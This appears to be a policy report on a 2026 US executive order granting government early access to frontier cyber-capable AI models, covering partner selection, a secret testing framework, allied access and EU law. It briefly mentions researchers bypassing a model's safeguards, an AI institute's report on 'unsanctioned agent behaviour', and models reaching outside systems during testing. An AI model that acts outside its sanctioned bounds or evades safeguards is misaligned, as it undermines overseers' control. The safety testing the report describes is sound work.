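The order counts the 30 days back from the first release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer wants its partners to start on 1 October, the government can have the model from 1 September, and the two sides can use that month to agree on the list. The public release comes later, and the order doesn't regulate its date. The order also doesn't provide for a verdict, so the developer can go ahead on 1 October whatever officials have found.

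The order also doesn't limit the government to testing. It leaves permitted uses, confidentiality, security and intellectual property to the framework. An agency could ask to use the model during the 30 days to search its own networks for flaws, or to run it with its safeguards off, and the order doesn't specify whether the developer should agree.

Joint selection is the largest change, because developers had until then mostly chosen their own partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The order also has no rule for settling disagreements, so if a developer wanted to admit a water company and officials objected, it would be unclear who prevailed, and the company would have nowhere to appeal. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order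 seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that officials could use such a role against companies that have "any sort of conflict with the administration", and Anthropic was suing the administration at the time.

A good argument for the government's involvement, though, is that officials could use their say to add small operators that a developer overlooks. A developer tends to start with large customers it already knows, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Section 2 of the order supports this argument by telling CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But the order relies on money that Congress has already appropriated, and a rural hospital that is invited still has to pay for the model and for someone who can use it.

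### From 90 days to 30

The government had some early access to AI models before June. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The order added the NSA's determination and the joint choice of partners.

Officials had disagreed for weeks over how much further to go. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some wanted the government to get new models first but not be able to block their release. The White House's cyber office was separately working on a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Tom's Hardware mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made review of new models mandatory.

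Trump was due to sign a later draft in May but postponed the signing. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The White House never released that draft, but press reports say it gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Mondaq calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation.

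The difference is large for a developer. AISI estimated in February that models' cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. A 90-day wait would take up almost two-thirds of that time, and a 30-day wait about a fifth. During a three-month wait, a competitor outside the framework could overtake the developer's model before anyone had used it. But with the shorter wait, testers lose most of the time they might need to find an unusual way around a model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service lists an insufficient review period among the order's possible gaps, along with narrow criteria and developers that decline to take part.

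Both leading developers welcomed the final order. Anthropic called it "an important step", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In a paper published the same day, OpenAI called for further measures, including a binding national framework and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's position reflects business interests as well as concern about safety, since large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones.

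### A clearinghouse for flaws

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches.

A clearinghouse could solve the problem of duplicate reports, which Project Glasswing had made worse. If 50 partners scan the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainer may get 50 reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse can combine them into one and tell the maintainer how urgent the flaw is. It can also get patches to organisations that have no access to a restricted model, so if it works well, limiting access to a few partners does less harm.

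But a central file of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such data in federal systems could make them a target. The order also has the Treasury consult the NSA, which attacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it contains no rule on whether an agency may keep a flaw secret for its own use. Funding was also a problem, because the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

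### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that more than a dozen sent representatives, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The companies that attended did not necessarily join the framework, and neither they nor the White House appear to have published a list of participants.

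Accounts differ on what the companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. Axios later reported that officials had shared a draft and received the industry's proposed changes. Both reports could be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final version. At the meeting, officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies relied partly on memory.

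Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the parties must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several parts of the administration take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

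Testers get more reliable results from a nearly finished model than from an early one, but the 30 days then burden the developer more, because it has little left to do but wait.

The leaked definition doesn't match the order very well. The order bases coverage on a measured cyber capability, while the definition's "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons or propaganda. One person described the definition to Axios in September as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework is narrower in another respect because it excludes open models, even though publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less capable of hacking. The exclusion has a practical reason, since nobody can choose a model's users once its weights are public. But officials could still review an open model before its release, and they told companies they were considering this,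 according to The Daily Signal.

The White House gave no public reason for keeping the framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that the secrecy might also deter companies left out of the briefing from volunteering, because they didn't know what they would be volunteering for.

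Officials have a case for keeping part of it secret. A published threshold would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry the United States, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, replies that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison is somewhat weak, since nobody can look up a model's hacking ability on a data sheet as they can a key length. Her argument is much stronger for the procedure, because publishing the deadlines, the responsible officials and the criteria for choosing partners would reveal nothing about how to attack a network.

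CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

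The leaks partly answer his first two questions: the framework covers some closed models, and only invited companies have seen it. His third has only an indirect answer. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before its release, so the framework evidently didn't stop OpenAI from sharing that model with Britain. Whether OpenAI needed Washington's agreement is not public. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the U.S. testing as voluntary and run by the NSA.

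### GPT-5.6 and the 13-day preview

The White House had influenced a major release well before the framework existed. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, but launched a limited preview instead. In an announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It said it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

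OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The White House therefore asked OpenAI to delay the public launch and start with a small group of partners, and it received their names. It is less clear who chose them. OpenAI's wording suggests that the company picked the partners and informed the government. However, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as "vetted" by the federal government, PYMNTS calls them "approved by the administration", and Gao reports that officials had to approve access case by case. OpenAI kept the final decision unless officials had to approve each partner, which would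 have given them a veto.

Later reporting makes a veto more plausible. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and adds that the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, required government approval under a programme named Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, which doesn't quite contradict the report, because a company could join a programme voluntarily and then have to submit its list for approval.

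It is also unclear what officials examined during the 13 days or whether they asked OpenAI to change anything. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts for such reviews. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The government could answer that it had little time to prepare, since the framework wasn't due until August. Amazon's researchers had just bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and a short preview among known users is an easy way to look for a similar problem. The preview was also much milder than the treatment of Anthropic, whose newest public model was unavailable to everyone from 12 June until 1 July.

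Even so, the request went further than Executive Order 14409, which provides for early government access and for collaboration over the first partners. The order gives officials no role in deciding when a developer may release a model to the public, which was the decision OpenAI postponed.

### Who got Astra's full cyber functions?

OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but in September it seems to have decided for itself to limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, because its safety policy required stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical.

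That doesn't establish who selected the testers. OpenAI does not appear to have published their names, and it is unclear from the available accounts whether officials approved them. OpenAI planned to give defenders looser limits through a branch of Daybreak. In July, CNBC's sources had said that the government had to approve Daybreak's partners. If that was still true in September, officials probably had a chance to object to the people or organisations on Astra's list.

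But the procedure may not have been so settled. On 9 September, Axios' sources said several questions about the framework were still unanswered, including how companies should approach the government before a release and who would have access to the models or review them. OpenAI may therefore have agreed the list in private conversations with officials, or drawn it up alone and told them afterwards. Most likely, OpenAI proposed names and the government could object, but this is an inference from what happened in July.

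### The accord of 29 September

The White House's next agreement with the industry concerned oversight inside the companies. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord on 29 September under which each company is to set up four layers of control and audit. These layers include strong internal controls to monitor what a company's models can do and whether they keep to their intended goals.

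Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for its controls. According to the broadcaster CNA, the controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

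The White House's account of the meeting doesn't mention early government access or a say over customers. The auditor and the board committee both work for the company. The audits could still affect who gets a restricted model, since an auditor may find that a company protects its partner accounts badly. But the accord appears to add supervision by the companies themselves, and doesn't replace the private framework under which officials review models before release.

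### Licensing in all but name?

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require a company to get official permission before selling a model or penalise it for selling without permission, as an ordinary licensing system would. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the President couldn't have created such a requirement by order alone. He would have needed a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invoked none.

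The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send its export-control letter ten days after the order without breaching it, and the President could still use the Defense Production Act. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, which is fair as a criticism of a political promise but not as a legal claim.

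The government has used several degrees of pressure, and the word "licensing" tends to blur them:

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Type | Stated consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Objected to about 70 new users of Mythos Preview | Request | None |
| Early June | Asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom | Request | None |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order | Civil and criminal penalties |
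| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | Condition | Unlisted organisations stayed under the order |
| Late June | Had OpenAI begin GPT-5.6 with a limited preview | Request | None |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls after commitments from Anthropic | Condition | Commerce could restore the controls |
| July | Reportedly began approving partner lists | Disputed | None known |
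| August | Offered companies the 30-day framework | Request | None |

Only the letter of 12 June legally compelled a developer to do anything, and the two conditions depended on it. But other companies could also see from the letter what might follow a refusal. Within two weeks, OpenAI received a request that stated no penalty, but it knew that Anthropic had lost its newest models after resisting informal pressure. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that the White House was running a "soft compliance system". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once officials decide that its model is a security risk. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

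People who seldom agree about regulation reached similar conclusions about the order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Center for American Progress noted that Biden's order had only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small by comparison.

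Support for government reviews, as well as fear, may explain the companies' cooperation. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI asked for mandatory testing, and Gao reports that Anthropic supports giving the government power to block high-risk models. Altman's public statement that he had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 counts against this explanation in that case. OpenAI had also asked for tests by a civilian agency under a binding law, but it got a request from the White House.

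The licensing label fits best in late June and early July, when officials decided when two leading developers could release their newest models to the public and, in practice, both releases needed their agreement. The case for the label is weaker for the period since August, because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which companies have used it, and public accounts of Astra's release don't describe a similar delay.

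In one respect developers are worse off than they would be under real licences. A licence normally allows its holder to sell the product, and the authorities must give reasons before withdrawing it. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the Commerce Department sent a letter that stopped the model three days after launch. A "green light" for GPT-5.6 gave OpenAI no firmer protection, since Commerce could still send it the same kind of letter.

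The lack of published rules also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the President's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

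Such a law would help developers, although they can already contact the White House directly. It could help rejected organisations even more, because they currently have no way to find out who refused them or why, as was the case for those left out of Mythos Preview in April.

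## Other governments: what access they obtained and what they can demand

A foreign government that wants a restricted American model needs the developer's agreement and, increasingly, the White House's. Britain had access to Mythos Preview before the model launched in April 2026, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get a model from the same family until September. By then, the White House wanted American officials to test new models before British officials did. Neither Britain nor the European Union had a law that could force a developer to supply a model it offered only in the United States.

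### Britain's early lead

AISI, a body created to test models, evaluated Mythos Preview before its release. The NSA's British counterparts said in April that they had the model through AISI, according to Axios. On 1 June, Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* still described the British government as the only known holder outside the United States. AISI later studied Mythos 5 and published a report on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour".

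Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model, but said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

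Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Politico later reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wants to secure American systems before partners get a model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which retells Politico's report. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

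A few British testers would hardly have slowed the patching of American systems, though wanting to patch those first is understandable. The White House's concern makes more sense if it feared a leak, or if American agencies wanted to use newly found flaws before an ally learned of them, but the official mentioned neither reason.

The claim that the policy has been constant is hard to check. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra fit the policy if American officials had tested both models first. In that case, Britain got access to OpenAI's models after the United States did, but had no access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, declined to submit a model.

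AISI could not legally demand access, because no British statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. Developers give it models voluntarily, and De Zoete attributed the institute's access to "trusted relationships". Those relationships are with companies, so they help little when a company's own government asks it to wait.

### The EU's five months of talks

European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate joining Project Glasswing, and Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 June the Commission confirmed "several productive meetings", according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. But ENISA said the two sides were still settling the conditions.

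Mediafax reported that one unsettled question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. A model that searches a network for flaws has to read the network's code and settings. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer could end up with a list of unpatched flaws in the systems of European public bodies. Anthropic had reason to want such records, because monitoring is one of its main protections against misuse.

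Commerce's June letter complicated the negotiations. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get that version.

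BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra widely a week earlier, so this access was a smaller concession unless it came with looser limits on cyber use.

| Body | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Mythos Preview | Before the April launch |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before the September release |
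| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | None at launch, 1 September |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 to 13 November, before release |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 | Confirmed 10 September, three months after the model's launch |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed in September, after release began |
| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | None as of 10 September |

ENISA got access to Mythos Preview five months after its launch. AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities double in slightly less time than that. The delay mattered most for systems that only European bodies run, because American partners' patches didn't cover them.

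Britain probably fared better than the EU because AISI, which had tested frontier models since 2023, could offer developers findings to help them improve their models' safeguards. ENISA mainly wanted help with defence, and it serves 27 member states. Legal power doesn't explain the difference, because the EU has a far stronger AI law than Britain.

### Other countries and their central banks

There is much less public evidence that the governments of Canada, Australia, Japan or India have had access. Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June reached organisations in more than 15 countries, but admitting a power company doesn't give its government the model. Organisations can also lose access, as SK Telecom did when the White House asked Anthropic to remove it. Amodei had said he was interested in offering Mythos to governments allied with the United States, but warned against using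 it for undemocratic purposes or against citizens.

A country can be exposed to a model's risks without having access to the model. Mint notes that an Australian government website was reportedly among the outside systems that AI models targeted during testing.

Central banks and banking supervisors may find it easiest to go through the banks. A supervisor can ask a bank that has the model which flaws it found and how quickly the bank fixed them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors can also inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical. In November 2025 they designated the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds later offered Mythos Preview. But those inspections examine whether a supplier is reliable and wouldn't entitle a central bank to run the model on its own payment system.

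### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps:

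1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check that the developer is complying. It must give its purpose and set a deadline.
2. Under Article 92, if that information isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access over the internet or by other technical means, including access to source code.
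3. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned $47 billion in a year, which was Anthropic's annualised rate in May, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

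The Commission can demand more than American officials can under Executive Order 14409, which relies on cooperation. It can also demand more than the Biden administration claimed it could under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because the Commission can examine the model itself as well as the developer's reports on it.

But the Commission can use these powers only to supervise. It could test whether a model helps criminals break into hospitals, but the Act doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in hospital networks. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission no general right to the early access that AISI has had.

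### Does the Act reach a model kept out of Europe?

The EU AI Act generally gives the Commission no powers over a general-purpose model that has not been placed on the EU market. A developer places a model on that market when it first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if it does not charge. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at launch. Giving a single German bank access would probably have placed the model on the EU market. The Act also covers some AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU, but that rule does not extend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

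The Commission's best argument would be that Fable 5, the public version, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. The AI Act distinguishes a model from the products built on it, so if Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, it has arguably placed the shared model on the market. The Commission could then ask to evaluate that model without its filters. The same argument would cover Mythos 5.1 if it shares a model with Fable 5.1 and Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe.

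Anthropic could argue that the Commission may evaluate only the version Europeans can buy. That seems the weaker reading, since Article 92 refers to access to the model and allows technical means of access beyond those an ordinary customer has. But if the US government required an export licence for the unfiltered version, Anthropic might be unable to obey both governments.

It is harder to say whether giving ENISA, a public agency, a copy of Mythos 5 counts as supply in the course of a commercial activity. The answer could depend on whether ENISA is testing the model for Anthropic or using it like any other customer.

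The Act also gives the EU little bargaining power over a model that isn't offered in Europe. The harshest measure it allows against a model is removal from the European market, which doesn't threaten a developer that has kept the model out. Its fines apply to breaches of the Act, and staying out of the market isn't a breach. Strict enforcement could even encourage a developer to offer its restricted models only in its home country, by making it more burdensome to reach European customers.

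### Europe's emergency orders

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, is closer to the Defense Production Act. It was a response to the shortages and border closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. The member states, acting through the Council, must first declare an emergency. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods.

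Unlike the recipient of an American rated order, a company can decline such a request if it gives reasons. If it accepts, the request becomes binding and takes priority over its other contracts. Lawmakers also intended these requests for physical goods and for companies established in the EU. A developer's Irish subsidiary might qualify, but remote access to a model is a service, and the American parent decides who gets it. The Commission could therefore ask for priority but probably couldn't force an unwilling developer to supply a restricted model.

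The EU's Chips Act comes closer to compulsion. During a declared semiconductor crisis, the Commission can require certain chip plants, mainly those with a special status or public support, to fill priority orders first. This power could help a European AI developer get chips, but it doesn't cover AI models.

Both laws are most useful when a company is already in Europe and makes what the Commission wants. The Defense Production Act is stronger partly because it gives the government broader powers to compel companies, and partly because the leading developers are American. A foreign government with an identical law would still struggle to enforce an order against a company whose staff, servers and executives were in California.

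### Allies after the June cut-off

After the June cut-off, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, because Commerce's list of exempted users named only US institutions. Foreign institutions faced a longer and less certain wait.

Mondaq warns that in companies with staff in several countries, a team in the United States may have tools that it cannot lawfully share with colleagues abroad. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the order, complained that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business.

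Foreign governments accused Washington of punishing its allies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account based on Financial Times reporting. The Commission called security a "common problem" and said measures should not discriminate against partners. In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

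The UK and the EU have mainly tried to secure access, the UK through AISI's ties with developers and the EU through ENISA's long negotiation. A contract can only partly protect that access. Anthropic could promise ENISA a year of service, but it would have to stop if the US Commerce Department required an export licence the next day. Only the US government can promise not to apply its own export controls, and even a written promise would offer little protection if officials could withdraw it whenever circumstances changed.

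A government with a domestic model would not depend on an American developer, but it might still depend on the US government, because training and running the model takes advanced chips, many of which come from American companies or fall under US export rules. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil became subject to new licence requirements for such chips in November.

Once a ministry has downloaded the weights of an open-weight Chinese model, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch the model off, and the ministry can run it on a closed network without revealing its own security flaws to anyone. But criminals can download the same weights and remove the safeguards, and the ministry would need to check for hidden behaviour that its tests might miss. For security work, choosing the open model over a restricted one is worthwhile only if the open model is nearly as capable, or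 if the ministry expects to lose access to the restricted one at a bad moment.

### Holding models back while selling AI abroad

American officials have their own reason to worry about that last option, because they want foreign governments to build on American technology. The Commerce Department runs a programme that packages American chips, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications for foreign buyers. The department's export-promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, invited proposals in April and spoke of delivering "secure, scalable AI systems to trusted partners around the world".

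Applications were open from 1 April to 30 June. For the last 18 days of that period, the same department's controls kept foreign customers from using Anthropic's newest models.

On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions". The newspaper cited people familiar with the plans, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The aim is to help American companies compete with Chinese ones such as Huawei, which has expanded in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Commerce offers selected companies faster export licences, government help abroad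 and access to federal financing, according to the programme's website.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that it had chosen 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selection brings government help in finding buyers but no export contract. From 30 November, companies could also apply with a package built around a single foreign deal.

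If Anthropic receives the reported designation, Commerce will be recommending it to foreign governments while the Pentagon excludes it as a security risk. A buyer might reasonably ask which department to believe. Officials could reply that the Pentagon's objection concerns military systems and does not cover a foreign health ministry's software.

Washington tries to sell chips widely while keeping control. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal to allow tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced semiconductors to go to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the new licence requirements on the five countries, where it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced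 Semiconductors*, 2026). It exempted companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided they file certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, so Malaysia gets nearby computing power that an American company runs.

The rule also abolished an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That control belonged to a Biden-era rule that Commerce had never enforced, so its removal changes little in practice. But it leaves foreign buyers with less published guidance about models than about chips. A Brazilian agency that wants a restricted model has no public rule to consult, whereas a Brazilian company can look up whether it needs a licence for a chip. The next restriction on a model could again come in a private letter to the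 developer.

The two American aims can be compatible if officials hold back only the strongest cyber functions, or do so for a short and known period. For example, a foreign hospital can buy an ordinary model for its records while AISI waits 30 days to test a restricted one. The aims conflict when Washington withdraws a public model without warning, as it did with Fable 5, because every foreign buyer then has to consider whether the product it has built on could be withdrawn next. Publishing a maximum delay for allies would do the United States little harm if the delay is really meant to give it time to patch its own systems, and it would help Commerce's sales teams reassure those buyers.

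## The Nvidia discussions and Congress's rewriting of the Act

Nine months after threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, senior Pentagon officials reportedly considered using it to pressure Nvidia, whose chips most leading AI developers depend on. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of several extramarital relationships. One of the women is suspected of links to Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bericht*, though China rejects the spying allegations. Days after Huang resigned, the board said it did not plan to bring him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

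### What the Washington Post reported

The Washington Post reported on 25 November that, during the weekend before the vote, Defense Secretary Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act as leverage. The Post cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a news site that relayed the report. Two of them said that Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, also took part. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could use the Act to "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects".

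A Pentagon official, also unnamed, said the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or the under secretary had made such a proposal. Nvidia declined to comment. The Post left open whether anyone had mentioned the idea to the company, or whether it had reached President Trump or Vice President Vance. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the discussions as a threat. That fits either account, because directors who had never heard of the idea would not have seen it as a threat either.

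The week before, the investor Balaji Srinivasan had suggested in a public post that the Pentagon might use the Act to restore Huang. Officials could have discussed the suggestion without planning to act on it.

The evidence that the administration pressed the board in other ways is much stronger. Trump confirmed that he had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. He told CNBC that the directors had wanted guarantees that Huang was no threat to national security, and that the administration had given them assurances. Nvidia said it had relied on input from senior levels of the government.

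The Wall Street Journal's editorial board went further, suggesting that Trump had promised not to punish Nvidia over possible export-control or securities violations if it rehired Huang, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. If so, Nvidia's board had a stronger reason to agree than the Defense Production Act could have given it, but neither side has confirmed the suggestion.

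### Why the Act can't appoint an executive

Title I lets the President decide which orders a company fills first and how it distributes what it makes. It gives him no say over who runs the company, which state corporate law leaves to the board. The priority power also excludes employment contracts. Officials reportedly argued that Huang was vital to national security, but a good defence reason doesn't expand what the President may order. Pete Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown University, told the Post it was unclear how the Act could be used to reinstate Huang.

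A threat to redirect production could still worry a company's board. Suppose the Pentagon placed rated orders for 30% of the chips Nvidia had promised to cloud companies and AI developers for one quarter. Nvidia would receive roughly the usual price, so its immediate loss might be small. But the customers who went without could have half-empty data centres, and some might buy from a competitor next time. If the military wanted different chips, Nvidia might also have to change its manufacturing plans. The Act would protect Nvidia from damages claims over the late deliveries, but not from losing customers.

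The threat would have had little legal support. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies the Act, told the Post that the law's text doesn't support tying up Nvidia in government contracts. An order meant to bring back a chief executive would also be hard to reconcile with Commerce's rules, which require an approved programme and a real need for the goods. The Pentagon would have had to pay for the chips, and a rated order doesn't bind the foreign factories that make many of them.

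Greenwalt thought export controls would have been a more effective threat. The Commerce Department can hold up a licence without buying anything, and Nvidia needs licences to sell its advanced chips in several large markets.

Directors may take a threat seriously even if they expect to win in court. They weigh a few months of disruption against giving in, and in November they were doing so while the scandal was hurting share prices. Still, the evidence of a threat is much weaker for November than for February, when Hegseth made his demand to Anthropic's chief executive in person.

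### From 30 September to 11 December

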